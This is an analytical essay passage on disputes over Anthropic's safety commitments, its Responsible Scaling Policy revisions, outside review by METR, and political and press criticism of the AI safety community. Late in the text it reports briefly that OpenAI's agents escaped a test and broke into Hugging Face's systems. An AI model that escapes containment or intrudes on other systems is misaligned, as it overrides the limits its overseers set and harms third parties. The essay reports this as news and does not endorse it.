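These accounts don't quite match. A company that kept its best model in the laboratory could honor the promise Gwern describes while breaking the one Bloom reports. Anthropic's public position was weaker than either promise. It wrote in March 2023 that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had held back the first version of Claude in 2022. Neither statement committed it to anything. A year later it released Claude 3, advertising it as better than OpenAI's GPT-4. By 2026, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's models were very clearly the frontier.

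Habryka wrote that many of Anthropic's staff disputed the charge when he pursued it with them. Mowshowitz paraphrased the answer people eventually got as "oh we never promised not to do that". The philosopher Robert Long suggested that Anthropic's official position had never strictly implied such a promise, but that the company had given a strong impression of one and benefited from it. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, came close to agreeing. He thought talk of not pushing the frontier had helped recruit people who cared about safety, and he regretted whatever part he had played in it.

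The testimony is good evidence that Anthropic's people gave this impression, but not of exactly what they promised. Many of the witnesses know one another, and a phrase can become more definite as people repeat it. Habryka himself accepts that most of the evidence is private and looks ambiguous from outside. Still, Anthropic could easily have corrected the impression. Mowshowitz argued that it knew people were making major life decisions partly on this basis, and he saw no sign that anyone had corrected them.

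In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) now openly defends leading the field. He wrote that a leading company has more influence in moving its rivals toward safer practices, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thought Anthropic had made many mistakes in balancing these effects, but that its record still justified the strategy. The argument is respectable, but a company that had promised to stay behind the frontier could not have made it.

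### Three critiques in 2025

In March 2025, Daniela Amodei told Wired that she was no expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the term and thought it was a bit outdated. A post on the EA Forum then accused Anthropic of not being "consistently candid" about its ties to EA, borrowing the phrase OpenAI's board had used about Altman. Those ties include Daniela Amodei's marriage to Karnofsky, early money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, and her brother's EA pledge to give away a tenth of his income.

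In her defense, a person can have all these connections without considering herself an effective altruist, and after FTX few executives would have wanted the label. The same Wired article mentioned the marriage, so its readers are unlikely to have been misled. The remark was evasive but broke no commitment. It matters mainly to people who already suspect Anthropic of choosing its words to suit its audience.

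That September, Remmelt Ellen, who campaigns to stop AI development, made a more ambitious charge on LessWrong, arguing that Anthropic's founders had acted as "moderate accelerationists" since their days at OpenAI. They had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and published the research showing that models improve predictably with more computing power and data. According to Ellen, they reasoned each time that someone else would soon do the same, and then they left OpenAI and built a competitor.

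Most of this history is public, so readers could check it, but they couldn't check what would have happened if the founders had acted differently. If other companies would have enlarged their models a few months later anyway, the founders did little harm, and their safety research may outweigh it. If nobody else with enough money believed in large models, as one LessWrong user had argued in 2020, the founders may have sped up AI development by years. "Accelerationist" is also an unfortunate word, because it normally describes someone who wants AI to go faster, and Ellen's evidence is about the effects of the founders' actions, not their intentions. A reader could accept every fact in the post and still think the founders acted in good faith, whether or not their decision turned out well.

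Mikhail Samin, another safety advocate, went further in November 2025 and argued that Anthropic would be untrustworthy unless its governance changed. He collected the reports about the frontier promise, changes to the company's safety policy, its lobbying on AI bills and its non-disparagement agreements. He concluded from these that Anthropic's leaders told safety-minded people what they wanted to hear, and that employees should not count on the leaders to do the right thing under pressure.

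His argument about governance concerns the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company designed the trust so that the trustees would eventually choose a majority of the board and could put safety ahead of profit. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the trust is weakest when investors are united. Mowshowitz has a similarly low opinion of the trust. He thought it was a missed opportunity, though better than nothing.

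Some readers object that posts like Samin's spread distrust through many loosely supported charges without establishing a single breach. They have a point, though weak charges can add up if they are independent. If each of ten independent charges is 1.2 times as likely to surface when a company is untrustworthy, together they multiply the odds that it is untrustworthy by about six, which would raise a suspicion of 20% to 61%. But if a determined critic could find ten such complaints about any company of Anthropic's size, the length of the list is not evidence against Anthropic.

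Requiring critics to prove every charge makes criticism too much work, because most of the evidence is inside the company and outsiders have limited time to investigate. If only airtight cases can be published, a company that keeps its secrets well will face very little criticism. Rohin made a similar argument when Omega criticized Conjecture.

A sensible compromise is to let critics publish weak charges as long as they separate them from the strong ones. The change log of Anthropic's own policy supports one of the strong charges. In the first version, Anthropic promised to work out the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. It dropped this promise on March 31, 2025, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. That may well be true, but the promise would have applied about two months later, in May, when Anthropic activated its third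 safety level, the first with substantial requirements.

### What version 3 dropped and added

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, used if-then rules. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before continuing. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) began by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, omits that sentence.

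| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | It would delay only in two situations that depend on its rivals |
| Future safeguards | Safety levels set out two steps ahead | Plans for the next step, with stricter measures recommended to the whole industry |
| Security against hackers backed by states | Required at a higher level | Recommended to the industry |
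| AI that automates AI research | A case that risks were acceptable, once AI could replace a junior researcher | A similar case recommended to the industry, at a higher threshold |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |
| Safety goals | Mostly requirements | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals |
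| Outside review | Input from outside experts | Published reviews, compulsory in narrow circumstances |

The old commitment was looser than it sounded because a footnote contained an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened the clause so that it could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund say version 3 changed Anthropic's starting point from strong safeguards, which it could relax if others were careless, to weaker ones, which it will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

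Part of the pledge to delay remains. Anthropic will hold back a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. It will also hold back if every rival with such a model can make a strong case for its model's safety and Anthropic can't yet make an equally strong one. Both conditions are hard to meet, and Anthropic judges whether they have been met.

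External review is the most promising addition. Reviewers would see an almost complete copy of a Risk Report, have 30 days to comment, and could publish their disagreements as long as they kept trade secrets and similar information confidential. But the policy requires a review only when a report both covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that outsiders couldn't judge it. Karnofsky admitted that the threshold should ideally have been lower, and said it wasn't partly because of a lack of time. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a relative, partner or housemate who works there, which rules out a good part of the field in the Bay Area.

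### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) explained that its danger thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such a trial finishes. Governments had also lost interest in restraint, and one company alone might not be able to build the safeguards for the most powerful models. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which judged that security good enough to stop the most capable hackers was "currently not possible".

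Karnofsky defended the revision at length on LessWrong the same day. He argued, among other things, that if finding a model dangerous would oblige Anthropic to stop for years, everyone who assesses the model has a reason to conclude that it isn't dangerous. He thought this incentive was already distorting Anthropic's assessments and plans.

He also thought strict rules worked only when people could meet them. The old policy had made many departments cooperate on filters that stop users from tricking Claude into helping with chemical or biological weapons, and he doubted Anthropic would have managed this otherwise. The security rules had worked less well because people disagreed about what they required. Anthropic could not meet the rules for the next levels without pausing or coming close to it, and he expected that if it paused alone, it would look deluded while its rivals raised money and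 hired.

Williams and Freund largely accepted this. They thought Anthropic could keep the commitment and pause, keep it and later use the escape clause, or drop it openly. They preferred the last option because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to play down how much risk it was adding. In his post, Karnofsky also considered whether Anthropic should have written the new policy but held it back until it needed the clause. He leaned against this, though he didn't think it would obviously have been wrong.

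The defense is weakest where it treats politics as something Anthropic cannot influence. One reader objected that political will is partly up to Anthropic, whose chief executive had opened many of his essays by disparaging the idea of a pause. Williams and Freund argued more mildly that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for it than it had. Another reader pointed out that the European Union's code of practice already asks companies to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, so the kind of rule Karnofsky thought unattainable existed in some form.

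### Who had relied on the old policy

Hardly anyone wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had said it would. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he and Mowshowitz wanted the company to admit that it had broken a promise and to accept the consequences.

Habryka wrote that employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound Anthropic to the mast, like Ulysses, who had himself tied up so he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. Some had said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. His strongest evidence was a written reply by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, to someone who complained that the first version of the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger wrote that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently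 hadn't read the policy, and he called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes".

After version 3 appeared, Hubinger said that he had only been describing where the lines were, and had never claimed that Anthropic wouldn't move them. Habryka answered that a company hasn't committed to pausing under a certain condition if it can change the condition whenever it likes. Hubinger is right on a literal reading, since the policy always allowed for revision. But he had told a critic that Anthropic "commits to pausing", and most readers would take that as more than a description of current plans.

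Habryka exempted Karnofsky from the accusation against his colleagues, saying that Karnofsky had always been clear in their conversations. Another reader disagreed, quoting an earlier report by Karnofsky that described companies delaying their models "if needed". Karnofsky pointed out that the same report discussed escape clauses. He also asked for specifics, saying he had seen many claims that people had made important decisions because of the promise, but surprisingly few details of who had promised what to whom.

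The request was fair, and the replies only partly met it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, believed Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary rules at a time when governments might have considered stricter ones. He thought it plausible, but couldn't confirm, that the commitments had also helped bring in investors.

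Thomas answered him point by point. He thought staff had probably used the policy to dismiss critics at times, though he considered Hubinger's comment a bad example. He agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He believed the aim had been to make regulation more likely, and he declined to discuss fundraising. He also wrote that many employees, including himself, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad in 2023 and 2024 than they were, and that this showed poor judgment and deserved criticism.

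He also said that staff had been able to follow early discussion of something like version 3 since January 2025. So for 13 months, people inside Anthropic could have known that the central commitment might be dropped, while outsiders were still relying on it when deciding whether to work for the company or defend it. This fact, which came from an employee who supported the change, seems to me the most serious in the dispute, even though companies don't usually publish half-formed plans and the board approved the change only shortly before the announcement.

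Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that Anthropic keeps 80% of its hard promises or 30% of them, and so expects it to keep 55% on average. One broken promise should lower that expectation to 41%, and a second to 34%. A reader who counts only the safety policy as a broken promise should therefore be noticeably warier of Anthropic's next commitment, and one who also counts the frontier promise should be warier still. Neither reader has grounds to treat the next commitment as worthless. Mowshowitz went too far when he wrote that from now on "there are no commitments, only statements of intent", since the new policy contains several commitments, including the two promises to delay.

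### Reporters and forum users

Anthropic announced the change itself, and its officials explained it to TIME. Most of the public first learned from the press coverage that the policy had been fragile, but people on the forums had suspected this for more than two years. Habryka had set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, after Hubinger said there was a substantial chance of this. By April 2026 the market probability was about zero.

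TIME's Billy Perrigo reported that Anthropic was dropping "the central pledge of its flagship safety policy", and The Wall Street Journal wrote in a headline that the company "dials back" its commitments. Mowshowitz thought this framing left a lot out but wasn't wrong. Members of the community and people close to it were much harsher than either publication. Tegmark summarized Anthropic's position as a promise in 2024 and "Nvm" in 2026. Yudkowsky wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. Rob Bensinger thought he would have predicted the behavior of Anthropic and OpenAI better if he had assumed that many people in EA circles resembled Bankman-Fried.

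The reporters were less exact. Perrigo wrote that the old policy "categorically barred" Anthropic from training models above a certain level without safeguards, which overlooks the escape clause. Mowshowitz quoted the clause in full. Williams and Freund were the most careful. They traced how Anthropic had widened the clause, and three weeks later they updated their article to add a commitment they had missed. But Perrigo got Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, to say on the record that the company was not making "any kind of U-turn". He also published a warning from Chris Painter of METR that without fixed thresholds, danger might rise so gradually that no single moment sets off an alarm. Forum users then argued over both statements.

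### Later versions and an outside review

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic last updated its list of versions, on December 2, 2026.

- Version 3.1 (April 2) redefined the threshold for automated AI research and added that Anthropic might pause even when the policy didn't require it.
- Version 3.2 (April 29) let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an external review and gave it a veto over the choice of reviewers.
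- Version 3.3 (May 26) revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.
- Version 3.4 (July 8) redefined the research threshold again and reduced the number of employees entitled to read the full Risk Reports.

The trust's new powers go only a little way toward meeting Samin's complaint. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and one other officer still decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The trust and the board must approve the assessment only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks its rivals are creating anyway. The board need only consult the trust before changing the policy.

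However, Anthropic now promises unredacted reports to fewer employees. It originally promised them to all staff with regular clearance, who could object if the public version left out too much. Since July, the policy has required Anthropic to show them to at least 200 employees, while the rest of the staff with clearance get a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some of the material and the company's growth.

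The research threshold decides when the strictest parts of the policy apply. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), one way to cross it was for AI progress to run at twice the speed expected without AI's help. If companies would normally make their models the equivalent of 9 times bigger in a year, doubling the speed would mean 9 × 9, or 81 times. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing. If progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools brought it back to normal, that might have crossed the threshold in April but no longer could after the July change. Anthropic reasoned that steady progress gives little cause to expect explosive progress. Someone suspicious of the company would notice that it made the threshold harder to cross as its models got closer to it.

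On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't reached the threshold by itself. But the next day, it announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

Both sides can cite this as evidence. Anthropic had removed the most serious consequences of crossing that threshold less than nine months before it crossed it, as a cynic would expect. But Karnofsky had predicted that people would find it easier to admit to dangerous capabilities once the admission no longer forced them to stop, and Anthropic did admit to one early, in a document meant for investors. The compulsory external review may still not apply, because the policy requires it when a particular *model* crosses the threshold.

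Anthropic had let METR review its work anyway. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the filing, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen extensive private data. Anthropic could black out confidential passages, but METR could disclose that it had done so. This was a single review of one section, and Anthropic could decline another, but it is the clearest case of an outsider with access to the evidence contradicting Anthropic about its own models.

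The Roadmap also has a short track record. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to become better at breaking its own safeguards than all the outside hackers it pays to try. It had moderate confidence that it would do this by January 2027, and in October 2026 it reported success, based on its own assessment.

### How fairly the community judged

For the first few years, the community seems to have applied a gentler standard to Anthropic than to OpenAI. People accepted private assurances from friends about the frontier, and critics who doubted the safety policy met with impatience like Hubinger's. Few people would have accepted a comparable assurance from an OpenAI employee after the exit agreements came out. Prior trust excuses some of this, but it doesn't excuse dismissing the question of what a commitment was worth if Anthropic could rewrite it, because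 anyone could have answered that by reading the policy.

By 2026 the bias, if there was one, may have reversed. A reader of Mowshowitz's post was distressed that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking safety promises more than they punished OpenAI "for laughing at the idea of safety". Some of the difference is reasonable, since a company can only betray people who relied on it. But the reader was right to worry, because if a lab that makes promises and revises them openly gets more abuse than one that never made any, other labs will learn not to make promises.

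The argument about version 3 was mostly about the policy, and seldom about the people involved. One reader found it astonishing that others could write at such length without mentioning that Amodei stood to become a billionaire, as did Karnofsky by marriage. I think the others were largely right to leave it out, because anyone could test Karnofsky's reasoning about incentives. His wealth matters more for the claims readers couldn't check, such as how hard the next safeguards would be to build.

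Quite a few people publicly changed their minds, in both directions. Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and became more favorable as they studied the details. A LessWrong participant told Habryka that his opinion of such policies had held up better than their own, and promised to write about why. Hubinger now thinks people should put less faith in the idea, because it depended on governments turning the policies into law. This was a much better response than the ten comments on Hao's article in 2020, although people had two and a half years to think about this dispute.

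Anthropic and its staff differed in how much they conceded, and Thomas conceded the most. Karnofsky wished the first version had not given so strong an impression of a unilateral promise, and Sam Bowman, another of the company's researchers, wrote that it had misjudged what the political environment would be like. In its official announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that parts of the plan had failed but presented the new version as the natural development of a "living document". A LessWrong commenter called that description "pretty misleading", since people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards, not to drop the if-then rules altogether, and Mowshowitz agreed.

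Some critics also spoke out despite the prospect of Anthropic's money. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), released just before Anthropic's shares went on sale, announced that the center had signed a statement accusing the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. (Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, has advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.) The next day, Nate Soares of MIRI argued in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that people who justify building a technology they think might kill everyone by saying others would build it worse have a special duty to change the circumstances that force that choice on them. He also accused Amodei of dodging a television interviewer's question about whether AI could kill all humans.

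Amodei answers such critics by saying that Anthropic has repeatedly made sacrifices for its principles. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*, reported his claims that it had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. Those are real sacrifices if he describes them correctly, and they count against the theory that Anthropic will always take the money. They don't answer Soares, who was asking for a different kind of effort. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, written a few days after Amodei's reply, concluded that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough, a judgment many in the community would probably share.

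In April, Mowshowitz also wrote that he expected Anthropic to go ahead with its models almost regardless of the risk, and promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at a significant sacrifice. On November 30, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The old policy had covered training as well as release, and Amodei still considers a pause in development infeasible and undesirable. As of early December, the pause had lasted less than a week, too short to meet Mowshowitz's condition for admitting he was wrong.

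## Criticism from journalists and political opponents in Washington

Nearly everyone who argued about Anthropic's safety policy wanted AI companies to be more careful. In Washington, some critics want the government to deal with the harms of today's AI first, and others want it to leave the industry alone. Both groups have used the AI safety community's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic to attack the community. If a member admits on a forum that a funder has a conflict of interest, an opponent may later quote the admission in a press release. This gives members a reason to concede less in public, even to critics who are right.

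### Politico and the Horizon fellows

In October 2023, Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that started in 2022. The three senators leading Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had a Horizon fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had recently proposed requiring companies to get a license to work on advanced AI.

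The arrangement is legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay such salaries, but some of the critics Bordelon interviewed thought it created a conflict of interest. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the AI industry was inserting its staff into Congress, potentially to write the rules for their own field.

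Other critics objected to the agenda. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought licenses would favor the few companies able to get them, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Subject | What Bordelon reported | The answer |
|---|---|---|
| Running the fellowship | Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows | It took no active part in screening, training or placing them, but would not say what it had spent since |
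| Choosing fellows | A 2022 document said the program would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks | Neither group screened for beliefs about AI risk |
| RAND | The think tank received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, and its chief executive became a trustee of Anthropic | RAND's rules stop funders from influencing its conclusions, and he had no financial stake |
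| Licensing | A RAND researcher said he had shown a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff, and asked others to keep it "off the public internet" | The proposal was not final |
| Moskovitz's shares | He took part in Anthropic's first funding round | Any profit would go to his philanthropy |

The organizations disputed what these facts meant but hardly any of the facts themselves. Bordelon also quoted the 2022 document's statement that the program valued ideological diversity.

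Stretton overstated the case by treating a foundation whose donor owns some Anthropic shares as the AI industry, and Bordelon identified only one fellow who had come from a lab. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that it was "misguided" to think that the group, its funders or its grantees were after money. But that didn't address the stronger objection from David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the congressional ethics office. He wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from, which lawmakers need because they can't check an assurance that someone's motives are good.

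The suspicion that licensing was meant to protect the leading labs was reasonable in 2023, because Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing. But Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had already opposed it because it looked like "picking winners". By 2026, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to a network of political groups that fights AI regulation. That donation would be odd if strict rules greatly benefited OpenAI. Anthropic has funded the other side, so the suspicion fits Anthropic better.

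In December 2023, Bordelon reported that RAND had played a large part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI. The same month, he reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Horizon and Open Philanthropy had both cited that association as a comparable program. Bordelon would have had little reason to write the story about Google and Microsoft if he only wanted to hurt effective altruism.

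The original article's subtitle said the network was "potentially" benefiting AI companies. Some people who shared the article were less careful. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) presented the possible benefit as the network's purpose, with a headline that accused it of infiltrating the government "to Create Silicon Valley Favoring AI Policies".

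### What forum users made of it

On the EA Forum, one commenter thought that Politico had a history of covering EA in bad faith and that it demanded much less proof from EA's critics than from its defenders. Another was frustrated that the article quoted Levine's argument that licensing would burden only companies with vast resources, then contradicted him without giving a reason. Raji had given the reason earlier in the article, so this complaint was only partly right.

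Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the fear of an AI catastrophe "speculative science fiction" and asked what its basis was. His remarks annoyed several people. A commenter replied that EA members had written a great deal about the basis, and that a reporter could have found it with a quick search.

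A dissenter answered that those posts were written for insiders, were full of jargon, and assumed that readers had already accepted Nick Bostrom's arguments. The dissenter also thought that Open Philanthropy's influence on Congress was a fact, and expected downvotes for saying so. They asked what would happen to a journalist who opened an account to understand the community and lost karma for every awkward question. When someone asked for an example, the dissenter asked why a movement that measures the effect of malaria charities so carefully had nothing similar for its spending on AI safety.

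The most useful comment came from someone who disliked sneering articles about EA but called it very reasonable to raise Open Philanthropy's investments, board seats and marriages as a conflict of interest. The commenter did not think less trusting people were acting in bad faith. The commenter also had a "70% hunch" that Horizon would look no worse than the usual dealings between foundations, companies and Congress, and asked to be corrected. Nobody in the thread tested the hunch, but Bordelon's report on Google and Microsoft gave it some support two months later.

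Another reader agreed that the funders' strategy of seeking influence inside AI companies deserved discussion. Holly Elmore had already argued that many EA institutions avoided funding public campaigns to pause AI because they wanted to keep that influence, and the reader found this unhealthy.

Commenters on the forum responded better than those in 2020, when nobody who attacked Karen Hao's article conceded anything about OpenAI. These commenters were just as irritated with the reporter, but some of them considered separately whether the conflict existed.

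### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported two days later that 100 million people had seen the posts. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, soon counted 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI received.

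Anthropic's staff mostly agreed with Coxon. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, had replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger had once described complaints about the vagueness of Anthropic's safety policy as lazy. Dario Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published an essay calling for the industry to slow down.

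To paddo, this meant that Coxon and his former employer had never disagreed about the facts. That conclusion goes too far, because Amodei didn't say which of Coxon's claims he accepts. Hubinger's concession was more valuable because he named something the company lacked.

### The administration's attacks

The Trump administration wanted no new AI regulation, and within days of the resignation its officials were attacking effective altruism. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) collected their statements. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accused it of using sanctimonious rhetoric to "strong arm" the military. Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were a hoax.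 *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (AFP, 2026), published by eNCA, reported that a White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families".

Some of the claims behind the attacks were accurate. In a 2024 survey, 70% of effective altruists described themselves as left-leaning, and some do favor open borders. Neither fact is relevant to whether Coxon was right about Anthropic. The attacks also may not have worked very well. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll from that month in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

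METR became a particular target because Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) called METR Anthropic's favored evaluator. It objected that METR's chief executive had supported open borders and that METR worked with RAND, which gets more than half of its money from the federal government. (In 2023, Bordelon's critics had distrusted RAND because of its private donor.)

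An executive's views on immigration, though public, are not evidence of whether METR's tests are sound. A relevant criticism would identify a report in which METR was too lenient with Anthropic. METR's November review was less reassuring than Anthropic's own assessment, which is some evidence against the idea that METR is a friendly evaluator.

### The case for a planned campaign

AI safety groups had faced suspicion of secretly working together a year earlier. In October 2025, TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reported that OpenAI had sent subpoenas to nonprofits that opposed its restructuring, including Encode. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, found it suspicious that several groups had objected after Elon Musk sued the company. Encode had filed a public brief supporting Musk's lawsuit, which shows that it agreed with him but not that they were secretly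 working together.

Coxon's resignation produced a more personal version. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has worked for decades on building human-level AI, had at first taken the story at face value. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, then argued that Coxon was a longtime believer in AI doom who had joined the labs, waited for his moment and gone public with the help of the EA network. His evidence was mainly biographical:

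- In 2021, before working at either lab, Coxon had been a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in changing politics.
- Newspeak House had reportedly received money from two EA funds.
- In 2022, Coxon had reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Goertzel admitted that the exact figure was online gossip.
- Coxon had told TIME that he hoped to work on informing the public about AI.

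If this is right, Coxon probably worried about AI before he worked at a lab, and people were wrong to picture him as an ordinary programmer who had a sudden change of heart. But Goertzel inferred the planning from Coxon's background and the size of his audience. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon told Axios he had left two months before his shares would have vested. Anyone trying to profit from the resignation would have waited until November, so the timing is evidence against Goertzel's inference.

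In late October, Justin Wang made a broader accusation in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper. His article, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026), alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-ordered slowdown. His account begins on July 21, when OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte each introduced an AI bill. On July 28, more than 1,000 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development.

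Two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, had helped organize the letter, and Wang traced their connections to EA. Page Hedley of Guidelight had held an EA Forum account since 2015, spoken at an EA conference and worked for Longview Philanthropy, which had once received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's foundation. Steven Adler, also of Guidelight, had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute and donated to a political committee that Anthropic largely funds. Lieu and Obernolte had both received donations connected to Anthropic.

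Most of these facts come from public records, and some show that the organizers knew each other's world well. The connection through the Roots of Progress Institute is weak, though, because the institute exists to promote technological progress. The letter's website also named both nonprofits, so their involvement was public. Nobody in EA planned OpenAI's accident. People who had wanted a slowdown for years made use of it, as campaigners in any field would.

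The speed of the letter suggests advance planning more strongly than the biographies do, because collecting that many signatures at rival companies in a week would normally take preparation. But angry employees can organize quickly. Within days of Altman's firing in November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff signed a letter demanding his return.

Such connections are weak evidence because they are easy to find. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a small group secretly planned the campaign. If it did, someone searching the organizers' histories might have a 95% chance of finding EA ties. If it did not, the chance might still be 80%, because so many people who work on AI risk have attended an EA conference or taken an EA grant. Finding the ties should therefore raise the reader's estimate only to 34%. A message from June discussing how to exploit the next accident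 would be much stronger evidence, but Wang did not report one.

### The money behind the backlash

Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has repeatedly criticized OpenAI. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published in the group's Model Republic, examines the people attacking AI safety. With the help of AI tools, Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts from X by searching for keywords, identified dozens of accounts and sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling EA a doomer cult, tying AI safety to the "woke left" and criticizing METR. All nine became much more common after Coxon resigned.

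Johnston found that many of the busiest accounts belonged to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups that the AI industry funds. He concluded that the charge of paid influence campaigning applied equally to the accusers and their targets. He also listed loud critics with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who regard safety fears as hype, and accepted that well-funded safety groups deserve skepticism.

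This analysis has much the same weakness as Wang's. People who oppose AI regulation loudly enough to show up in such a search are fairly likely to work in the industry, whether or not anyone is directing them. A sudden rise in posts after the biggest AI story of the year doesn't prove coordination either. Because Johnston chose accounts that were making the attacks, his sample can't show what share of all critics had industry ties. His analysis also leaves open whether the attacks were accurate.

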